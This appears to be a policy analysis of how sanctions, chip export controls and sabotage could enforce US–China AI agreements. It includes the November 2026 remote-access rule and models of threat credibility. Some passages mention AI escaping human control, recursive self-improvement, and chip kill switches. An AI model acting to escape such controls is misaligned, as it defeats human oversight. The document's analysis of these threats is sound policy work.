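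The endurance reading allows for a stronger response to a serious breach. A government that would lose 40 by letting the breach stand would run a risk of up to 40 percent, compared with 8 percent in a quarrel worth 8. Its threats should therefore be more believable than those it makes over soybeans or a trade deficit. But the breach may also be worth a great deal to the state that commits it. If that state would lose 50 by stopping, it could outlast the sender, even though the sender cared far more than in any tariff dispute.

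China might conclude from the retreats of 2025 that the United States will tolerate little economic pain. Research on reputation suggests some caution, since Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that yielding in one kind of dispute had little effect on challenges of another kind. But the American concessions went beyond trade. By trading away controls on chips and blacklisted firms, the United States gave China some evidence about how it weighs security against economic pain.

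The 2025 disputes were also unusually easy to settle because governments can halve a tariff, buy fewer soybeans or suspend a rule for two months, and reverse any of these steps later. A serious breach may not allow such partial steps, so each side might go much closer to its limit before giving way.

Economic pressure also worked slowly. Even the quickest retreat took three weeks, and after April 2025 ten weeks passed before rare earths began to flow again. Pressure this slow could not stop a breach completed within days, so the threat of it would have to deter the violator beforehand.

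## Narrow technology sanctions as a way to lower the sender's costs

In the disputes of 2025, China seems to have gained most from rare-earth controls, which cost it little. Other senders can copy this by restricting only a few goods that the target badly needs and that they can afford to stop selling. For the United States, the obvious choice is advanced AI chips. Most of the best ones come from the American company Nvidia, and China cannot yet make enough of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* generously assumed that Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei would double its output to four million AI chips in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, down from 4 percent in 2026, because Nvidia was growing faster.

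### What a narrower threat gains and gives up

In Drezner's model, a threat is credible when k × c_T is greater than c_S, where k is the weight each government puts on the other's losses. The table applies this to a full embargo, a ban on chips alone, and the same ban if the target retaliates. The last row assumes k is 0.8 for both governments.

| | Full embargo | Chip ban | Chip ban with retaliation |
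|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's cost (c_S) | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Target's cost (c_T) | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Threat is credible if k is above | 0.8 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| Largest concession if the target believes the threat | 2.0 | 1.4 | None |

The threat of a chip ban is much more credible. A sender with a k of 0.8 gains nothing by imposing the embargo but is 1.9 better off with the ban (0.8 × 3 − 0.5). However, the sender can win only a small concession by threatening the ban. Between adversaries, it gives up less than one might expect by choosing the ban, because even a believed embargo threat would win only 2.0. A hostile target finds an embargo easier to bear when the sender suffers too. The larger drawback arises when the sender's demand is all or nothing, because a target would rather lose 3 from the ban than abandon a policy worth 5 to it.

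Retaliation can make the threat not credible. If countersanctions raise the sender's cost to 4, imposing the ban leaves it worse off by 1.6, and it would back down at any cost above 2.4. The target's countersanctions must also be credible, but that may not be difficult. Suppose that withholding minerals would cost the target 1 and the sender 3.5. With a k of 0.8, the target values the sender's loss at 2.8, so it would retaliate. The target's total cost would rise to 4, but the sender would value that at only 3.2, which is less than its own cost of 4, so it still would not impose the ban. The sender may therefore make its threat of a chip ban more credible by stockpiling minerals than by any change to the ban itself.

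### The record of targeted sanctions

Governments have tried to make sanctions more precise since the 1990s, though mainly to protect civilians. *Targeted sanctions*, also called smart sanctions, are meant to hurt a government's leaders and their powerful supporters. Common forms are asset freezes, travel bans, arms embargoes and limits on luxury goods. They became popular after the embargo on Iraq, and by 2010 the UN Security Council had not imposed a comprehensive embargo in about fifteen years.

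Drezner (2011), in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart*, reviewed the research on targeted sanctions. He found moderate support for the view that they harm civilians less than comprehensive sanctions do. One study, for example, found that sanctioned governments treated their citizens more brutally, but that this effect was smaller when the sanctions were targeted. He found no evidence that targeted sanctions win more concessions, and in many ways they did worse. Researchers who compared the UN sanctions of the 1990s concluded that the comprehensive ones had achieved more. Arms embargoes changed the target's behaviour less than 8 percent of the time.

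Governments nevertheless grew more satisfied with arms embargoes. Drezner argues that this is because targeted sanctions solve a political problem for the sender. They let a government show that it is doing something, and they disturb trade so little that it can keep them in place indefinitely.

Financial sanctions had a better record, but mostly in cases from before 1990 that involved cutting off aid. Aid goes largely to friendly states, so this may be another sign that allies concede more. When the United States later tried to pressure Sudan, Russia and China by limiting their access to its capital markets, those countries found other financing at little cost. American warnings about money laundering worked better because foreign banks needed access to the American financial system. Narrow measures seem to work only when they withhold something the target cannot get elsewhere, and AI chips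 fit that description better than most goods.

Later research on UN sanctions also found little coercive effect. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group led by the political scientists Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, judged that targeted measures had changed the target's behaviour in about a tenth of episodes and limited its actions in just over a quarter.

These results may understate how well narrow sanctions work. A government that cares little about a dispute will tend to choose a measure that costs it little, so some sanctions may have failed because the sender had little at stake. Freezing a general's bank account also differs greatly from depriving a whole industry of computing power, so the results may not apply to technology sanctions. But they agree with Bapat and colleagues' finding that sanctions work better when they hurt the target badly.

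### The rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls stopped many shipments but left Chinese companies free to use the same chips in other countries. According to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), these companies could legally rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in places such as Thailand and Malaysia until November 2026.

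On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that takes effect while the public can still comment on it. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts to serve such customers.

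According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit for what counts as significant is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H200s, which score about 15,800 each. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the rule adds these together. A limit of 760 chips is very low for training a leading model. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek would need about 280,000 H200s to match one of the largest American data centres.

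Several exceptions keep the cost to American companies down. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies' own data centres there if the exporters file reports. Officials will decide case by case on licences for serving Chinese customers, so they can still approve some of this business.

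China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but also asked for talks. Ng reported that the Shenzhen meeting two days later left the chip dispute unresolved.

On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, whereas the original suspension lasted a year. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to obtain licences. China can therefore cut off the metals three weeks before many of its companies would lose access to rented chips, and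 the United States has some time to soften the rule by granting licences.

### Costs that a narrow ban does not remove

A chip ban costs the American economy little, but a few companies bear most of the loss. After the United States blocked sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter, mainly for chips it could no longer sell. That is about 0.015 percent of American GDP, but it gave one of the world's most valuable companies a strong reason to lobby. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how lucrative the Chinese market was for Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known critic of the controls.

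This influence can reach enforcement as well as legislation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American computing power. According to press reports, the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the bureau. Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted Megaspeed blacklisted, but Commerce blacklisted it only on 23 November, after the affair had become a public scandal. The November rule is formally Commerce's, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

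Chips are also easy to smuggle because they are small and valuable. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw over 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, ended up in China. Some exporters seem to have been unsure what the controls covered. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China.

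Leaks make a threat less effective by reducing the target's cost. If enough chips got through to lower c_T from 3 to 2 in the earlier example, the largest concession would fall from 1.4 to 0.9. To prevent leaks, the sender has to put pressure on other countries. The November rule warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to advanced chips. Acting on that warning against Malaysia or Brazil would bring back some of the costs that a narrow ban is supposed to avoid. The United States had a similar problem when the Helms–Burton Act penalised its allies' companies for trading with Cuba.

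Changing course also adds to the sender's costs. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May without enforcing it. Later that year the Trump administration traded away the ban on the H20 and the affiliates rule, which had been in force for only six weeks, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption of refusing licences for the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

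AI Central, a newsletter, argues that Chinese planners learned from each reversal that Washington could cut off American chips again at any time. China's response to the H200 fits this view. It ordered few of the chips, as Bessent said, even though IAPS estimated that buying as many as the United States would allow could raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. Distrust may not be the only reason, since Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad until November.

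### How far controls could widen the gap

Rhodium Group estimated how much American policy could affect the gap in AI computing power between the United States and China. It compared all the capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. Each scenario has two versions for 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

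| American computing capacity as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Stricter controls widen the gap between American and Chinese capacity in every case, and have the largest effect when Chinese production grows slowly. If American capacity in 2030 were 100 under either level of controls, China would have 20 under looser controls and about 6 under stricter ones, assuming slow growth in its production. With fast growth, it would have 33 under looser controls and 20 under stricter ones.

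The comparison changes if the controls affect Chinese production. Huang and other opponents argue that tighter limits only make China self-reliant sooner. In the extreme case, strict controls would cause the fast expansion and looser ones would keep it slow. The United States would then have five times China's capacity in 2030 under either policy, and would have gained only a temporary lead from strict controls. This extreme case is probably too pessimistic, since China was already trying to replace American chips when the United States was willing to sell them. But even a partial effect would make the benefits of strict controls smaller than in the table.

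Both scenarios also assume that the government ends smuggling and unregulated renting, which it had not managed to do by the end of 2026. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

A large gap in computing power may lead to a much smaller gap in what AI models can do. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, partly for reasons other than computing power, such as a crackdown on copying American models. How much such a lead matters depends on how AI develops, and Rhodium Group describes a dispute over *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Even a few months could matter enormously if fully automated AI research soon gave the leading country a decisive advantage, but if its effects came gradually,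 China could catch up before the delay made much difference.

### Denial and coercion

The debate over computing power is about denial, which works without China's consent. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the aim of the controls as pushing China back as far as possible while the United States expands its own capacity. Similarly, the November rule's stated purpose is to keep American chips from training models that could support weapons programmes, espionage or cyberattacks, and its summary lists no concessions China could make to have the restrictions lifted.

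China's foreign ministry nevertheless called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule makes no demand of China, so it does not coerce China by Drezner's definition, but it is coercive towards other countries because it threatens them with penalties if they tolerate evasion. The ministry had some reason to expect that the United States might later use the rule as a bargaining chip, since Washington had traded away earlier controls for minerals.

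A sender trying to deny the target technology only has to value the delay it causes more than its own costs, and it can see for itself whether the target is getting chips. If the sender wants to coerce the target, it must also make a believable promise to lift the sanctions.

The sender's interest in denial makes that promise harder to believe. In the example above, the ban leaves the sender 1.9 better off whether or not the target concedes. If the concession were permanent, such as the destruction of a weapon, the sender could accept it and impose the ban anyway. A target that expects this has no reason to concede. The target is safer offering something it can take back, such as continued access for inspectors, because the sender would lose that access by breaking its word.

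Denial also reduces the sender's leverage. If a full chip ban would cost the target 3 and export controls already cost it 2, the sender can threaten only the remaining 1. Even if completing the ban cost the sender nothing, the largest concession it could win would fall from 1.4 to less than 0.6. Peacetime sanctions had a similar effect in the simulation by Mayer and colleagues.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would suit coercion better than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, while a buyer keeps its chips after a dispute begins. Supporters of looser controls hope that China's dependence on American computing will give the United States this kind of leverage. In the meantime, Chinese companies could use the rented chips to train the models that the controls are meant to prevent. American cloud companies would also earn more from Chinese customers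 every year, so they would have more reason to oppose cutting them off.

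## Threatening a central AI producer over a broken AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a fixed size, and one of them then trained a model a hundred times larger, other governments would want to respond. But both countries are central AI producers, so sanctions on either would hurt whoever imposed them. Proposals for such an agreement differ on what should happen if a major power broke it, and most do not rely mainly on sanctions.

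### How the proposals would respond

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. A government could break the limit only by hiding a data centre or openly defying the inspectors, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring would not prevent open defiance.

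An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would judge violations. It could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend *protective actions*, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, governments would have to try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force.

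The Council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member accused of a violation. Either country could therefore block a finding against itself, and both can veto Security Council sanctions. American presidents similarly spared India by never determining that its missile purchase fell under the law. The World Trade Organization has a better rule for dealing with a powerful violator, because it authorises retaliation unless every member objects, including the member that requested it.

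Any member with credible evidence could still take protective actions alone, and the Council would review them afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions. But the draft lists sanctions among the steps that come before such actions, so on a literal reading the promise does not cover sanctions. A government that sabotaged a data centre would have more protection from countersanctions, at least on paper, than one that restricted trade.

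Scher and colleagues do not assume that sanctions would work, noting that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. They mention, as optional measures, switches that would let either power permanently disable the other's AI chips, and locks that would stop chips working without regular approval from several countries. Such a switch would act at once and disrupt little other trade, so a threat to use it would be easier to believe than a threat of broad sanctions. However, each government would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated dispute, and a violator could retaliate by disabling the other side's chips.

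In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose sabotage as the main deterrent, arguing that states will break AI treaties unless they fear force. They expect a balance they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect rivals to disable its project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. To keep this balance stable, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

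The advantages of sabotage over sanctions in this scenario are that it can stop a training run before it finishes and does not need the violator to concede anything. But sabotage risks war rather than economic loss, and that risk can also make a government hesitate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises this danger and adds that deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than halt it for good. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous.

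Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on verification and export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, democratic countries would coordinate limits, and their governments would then coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If those controls stay in force even while China complies, the United States cannot threaten to impose them in response to a violation.

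Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would apply pressure before a deal is signed. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Such pressure could also help enforce the deal, but only if the United States lifted it when China signed and could credibly threaten to reimpose it.

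### If the United States broke the agreement

China would have the strongest reason to punish an American violation, and would lose less by doing so than most countries would. American controls have already cut it off from the best chips, so it has little American AI left to lose, which makes a Chinese threat more credible. It also learned in 2025 that restricting rare earths could hurt American manufacturers with little harm to itself.

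Some American partners have more direct leverage over AI. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to manufacture them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. If these countries stopped selling to the United States, its computing capacity would grow much more slowly. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working, so stopping sales would not interrupt a training run already under way.

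Carrying out the threat would also do serious harm to the senders. Their chip companies would lose their largest customers, and the United States could retaliate by cutting off the American models and cloud services that their hospitals, banks and factories use. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on American help to defend themselves. A compensation fund could make up for the companies' lost sales, but it could not replace a military guarantee.

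The senders could instead ban only the forbidden model. Few people would depend on a new model yet, so the senders would give up little. The ban could deter an American company that hoped to sell the model around the world, but it would matter much less to a government that wanted the model for weapons or secret research.

Domestic law could deal with a company at even lower cost. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that it may be good to start with US regulation and later expand it into international coordination. Other governments would then need to consider sanctions mainly if the US government ignored or repealed its own rules.

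### If China broke the agreement

The United States would probably lead the response to a Chinese violation, but it has already used many of its narrow measures. China has bought few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, so withdrawing the remaining licences would do it little further harm.

Broader measures, such as high tariffs, financial sanctions or a ban on aircraft parts, would hurt China much more. They would also expose the senders to new limits on rare earths and the loss of a huge market. European and Asian governments would have to bear some of these losses, although under MIRI's draft they would at first have no vote on whether China had broken the agreement.

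The senders would lose less if China cut off access to its AI than if the United States did. China's developers have released many of their models openly, so foreign companies can run copies on their own computers. Beijing could stop releasing new models, but it could not switch off the copies already in use. An American provider can block foreign customers from a model that runs only in its own data centres. Sanctioning the United States therefore carries a greater risk of losing access to AI, although China can do more damage by withholding minerals.

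### Higher stakes on both sides

Governments might accept heavy losses to stop a model they thought could upset the balance of power or escape human control. In the Morgan and Miers game, higher sender stakes (v_S) make yielding targets less likely to bluff, because the sender is willing to impose sanctions even when a smaller share of refusing targets are bluffing. The table uses a sender cost of 8, but the sender incurs only 30 percent of it if the target complies early.

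| Sender's stakes (v_S) | Share of targets that are yielding (p) | Yielding targets that hold out | Threats that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 70% | 18% |
| 30 | 60% | 19% | 48% |
| 30 | 40% | 43% | 23% |
| 30 | 20% | All | None |

Tripling the sender's stakes raises the success rate from 18 to 48 percent if nothing else changes. But whatever makes the AI model frightening to the sender probably also makes it valuable to the target. As that value, v_T, rises, more targets become firm. If the share of targets that would yield falls to 40 percent, most of the gain disappears. At 20 percent, the sender never imposes sanctions, because a target that refuses is too likely to be firm.

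When the sender's stakes are 30, the threat is worthless if fewer than about 22 percent of targets are yielding. Raising the stakes further helps only a little, since at stakes of 60 and a yielding share of 20 percent, the threat would succeed 9 percent of the time. A sender can care a great deal about the violation and still have a weak threat, because sanctions cannot move a target whose own stakes exceed the harm the sanctions would do.

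### Whether a lead in AI would be decisive

The stakes depend partly on how much a lead in AI is worth. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could give one state a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over its rivals. Their argument relies on AI that does AI research without human help. Even a tenfold speedup could let a country make ten years of progress in one. It might then invent weapons or defences that its rivals could not match.

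Rhodium Group describes this kind of self-improvement as a spectrum and thinks the fully autonomous version is not yet possible but may be near. Amodei believes AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. Others, including Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, treat self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI.

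Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, places less weight on a research lead of a few months than on computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. Better AI makes this advantage more valuable because each chip can do more research or other work. If Parrack is right, a single forbidden Chinese model would threaten the United States less than it might seem, since China would have far fewer chips to run it on. A forbidden American model would alarm China more, because the United States could run many more copies.

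Governments that believe a lead in AI is decisive have a reason to accept almost any loss to stop a violator, but the same belief makes sanctions a poor tool. The violator would also endure almost anything to finish its model, and sanctions might not hurt it much afterward. Reputation would not help either, because a government that expects to lose all its power has no later disputes in which to benefit from having been firm. Kreps and Wilson's monopolist likewise stops fighting when few rivals remain.

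If the effects of AI are gradual, the violator has less to gain and sanctions have more time to work. Later disputes also matter, which gives the sender a reason to protect its reputation. But voters and companies in the sender's country have less reason to accept the losses that sanctions cause them. Sanctions are therefore most promising when a violation is serious enough to justify those losses but not so valuable to the violator that it would accept any loss for it.

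The fear of losing control of AI affects the two sides differently from the fear of losing a race. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, even the violator would gain nothing by building it. A government that understood this would stop without sanctions, but one that did not might go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders could accept even a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Convincing evidence of the danger would both raise v_S and lower v_T. Reliable inspections of the sender's own data centres would do the same, since they would give the violator less reason to fear losing the race.

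### What a sanction could still demand

A training run can finish before sanctions start to work. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s worked as efficiently, it would pass their draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and finish a run a hundred times larger in 11 days. Under the draft, an accused government has five days to explain itself, and another day to admit inspectors after the Council orders an inspection. The quickest retreat in the American and Chinese disputes of 2025 took three weeks.

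The violator can copy and hide the finished model's files, so compliance with a demand to destroy the model would be almost impossible to verify. States could still use sanctions to influence what the violator does next.

| Demand | How well outsiders could check it | What the violator would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | Poorly, because one hidden copy is enough | Possibly everything |
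| Stop using it for dangerous work | With difficulty, even inside data centres | The model and its permitted uses |
| Keep it from other states and the public | Well for an open release, poorly for a secret transfer | The model for its own use |
| Give up some AI chips | Fairly well, if the chips are on a register | The model, but fewer copies running at once |
| Train no larger successor | Fairly well, if inspectors can return | The present model |

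Scher and colleagues think that inspectors can detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous uses of an old one. This favours demands about chips and future training. Such demands are also easier to accept because they leave the violator with part of its gain. Suppose the model is worth 10 to the violator, with 4 coming from running it on a large scale and 3 from using it to build a successor. Sanctions that would cost the violator 5 could make it give up either the large-scale use or the successor, but not both, let alone the whole model.

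A smaller demand also gains the sender less. If a sender with stakes of 30 values preventing the successor at only 9, it can again justify only a threat with modest costs.

Delay makes even these demands less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. At that rate, a training run that uses a hundred times the limit has the same effect as about four years of progress in training methods. A ban on AI research is meant to slow this progress, but the forbidden model might help the violator find better methods. The violator's next model could then be more dangerous without exceeding the limit.

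The violator could also release the model to the public. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using models whose files are openly available, although governments could still prevent large modifications that need many chips. After a release, the violator would have nothing left to withhold and the sender would have many more users to worry about. The violator could therefore threaten a release as a countersanction, but carrying it out would give away its own advantage.

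The other major power can respond without a coalition by no longer obeying the limit itself. It would lose little trade and might regain its position, so the violator would probably believe the threat because carrying it out would serve the sender's own interests. But if the violator expected to stay ahead, the threat might not deter it, and carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues warn that a single withdrawal could lead others to follow.

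### The distillation dispute of July 2026

The nearest real case involved *distillation*, training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering investigations of Chinese AI companies and sanctions on them over accusations that they had distilled American models. China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry also promised to take "all necessary measures" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests.

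The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at around the same time as the leading American ones, that Chinese companies had long invested in fundamental research, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to open Chinese models, because losing access would make the start-ups less competitive. A target can learn about the sender's costs, c_S, from public appeals like this one.

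In late September Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an extension of the trade truce, so the dispute had not stopped the two governments from cooperating on trade. It is unclear whether Washington had ever decided to impose the sanctions, so the episode is weak evidence that it would back down from a firm threat.

The July threat had several of the weaknesses found in earlier cases. It reached China through reported remarks, with no announced deadline or list of penalties. China was protesting a new American tariff of 12.5 percent on the same day, so its reply may have been partly about trade. Sanctions also could not have undone any distillation that had already happened, since the resulting models existed and anyone could download some of them.

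The two governments also disagreed about what had happened and whether it was wrong. A treaty with a numerical limit would settle in advance what counts as a violation, and it would be easier to establish what had happened because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. An agreement that covered distillation would be harder to enforce, because distillation can look much like ordinary use of a model.

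Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies could respond without any concession from China by developing AI more slowly. Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Similarly, if the United States violated the agreement by training a forbidden model and let customers use it, Chinese companies could copy some of its abilities, so the violation would give the United States a smaller lead and leave both countries with more dangerous AI.
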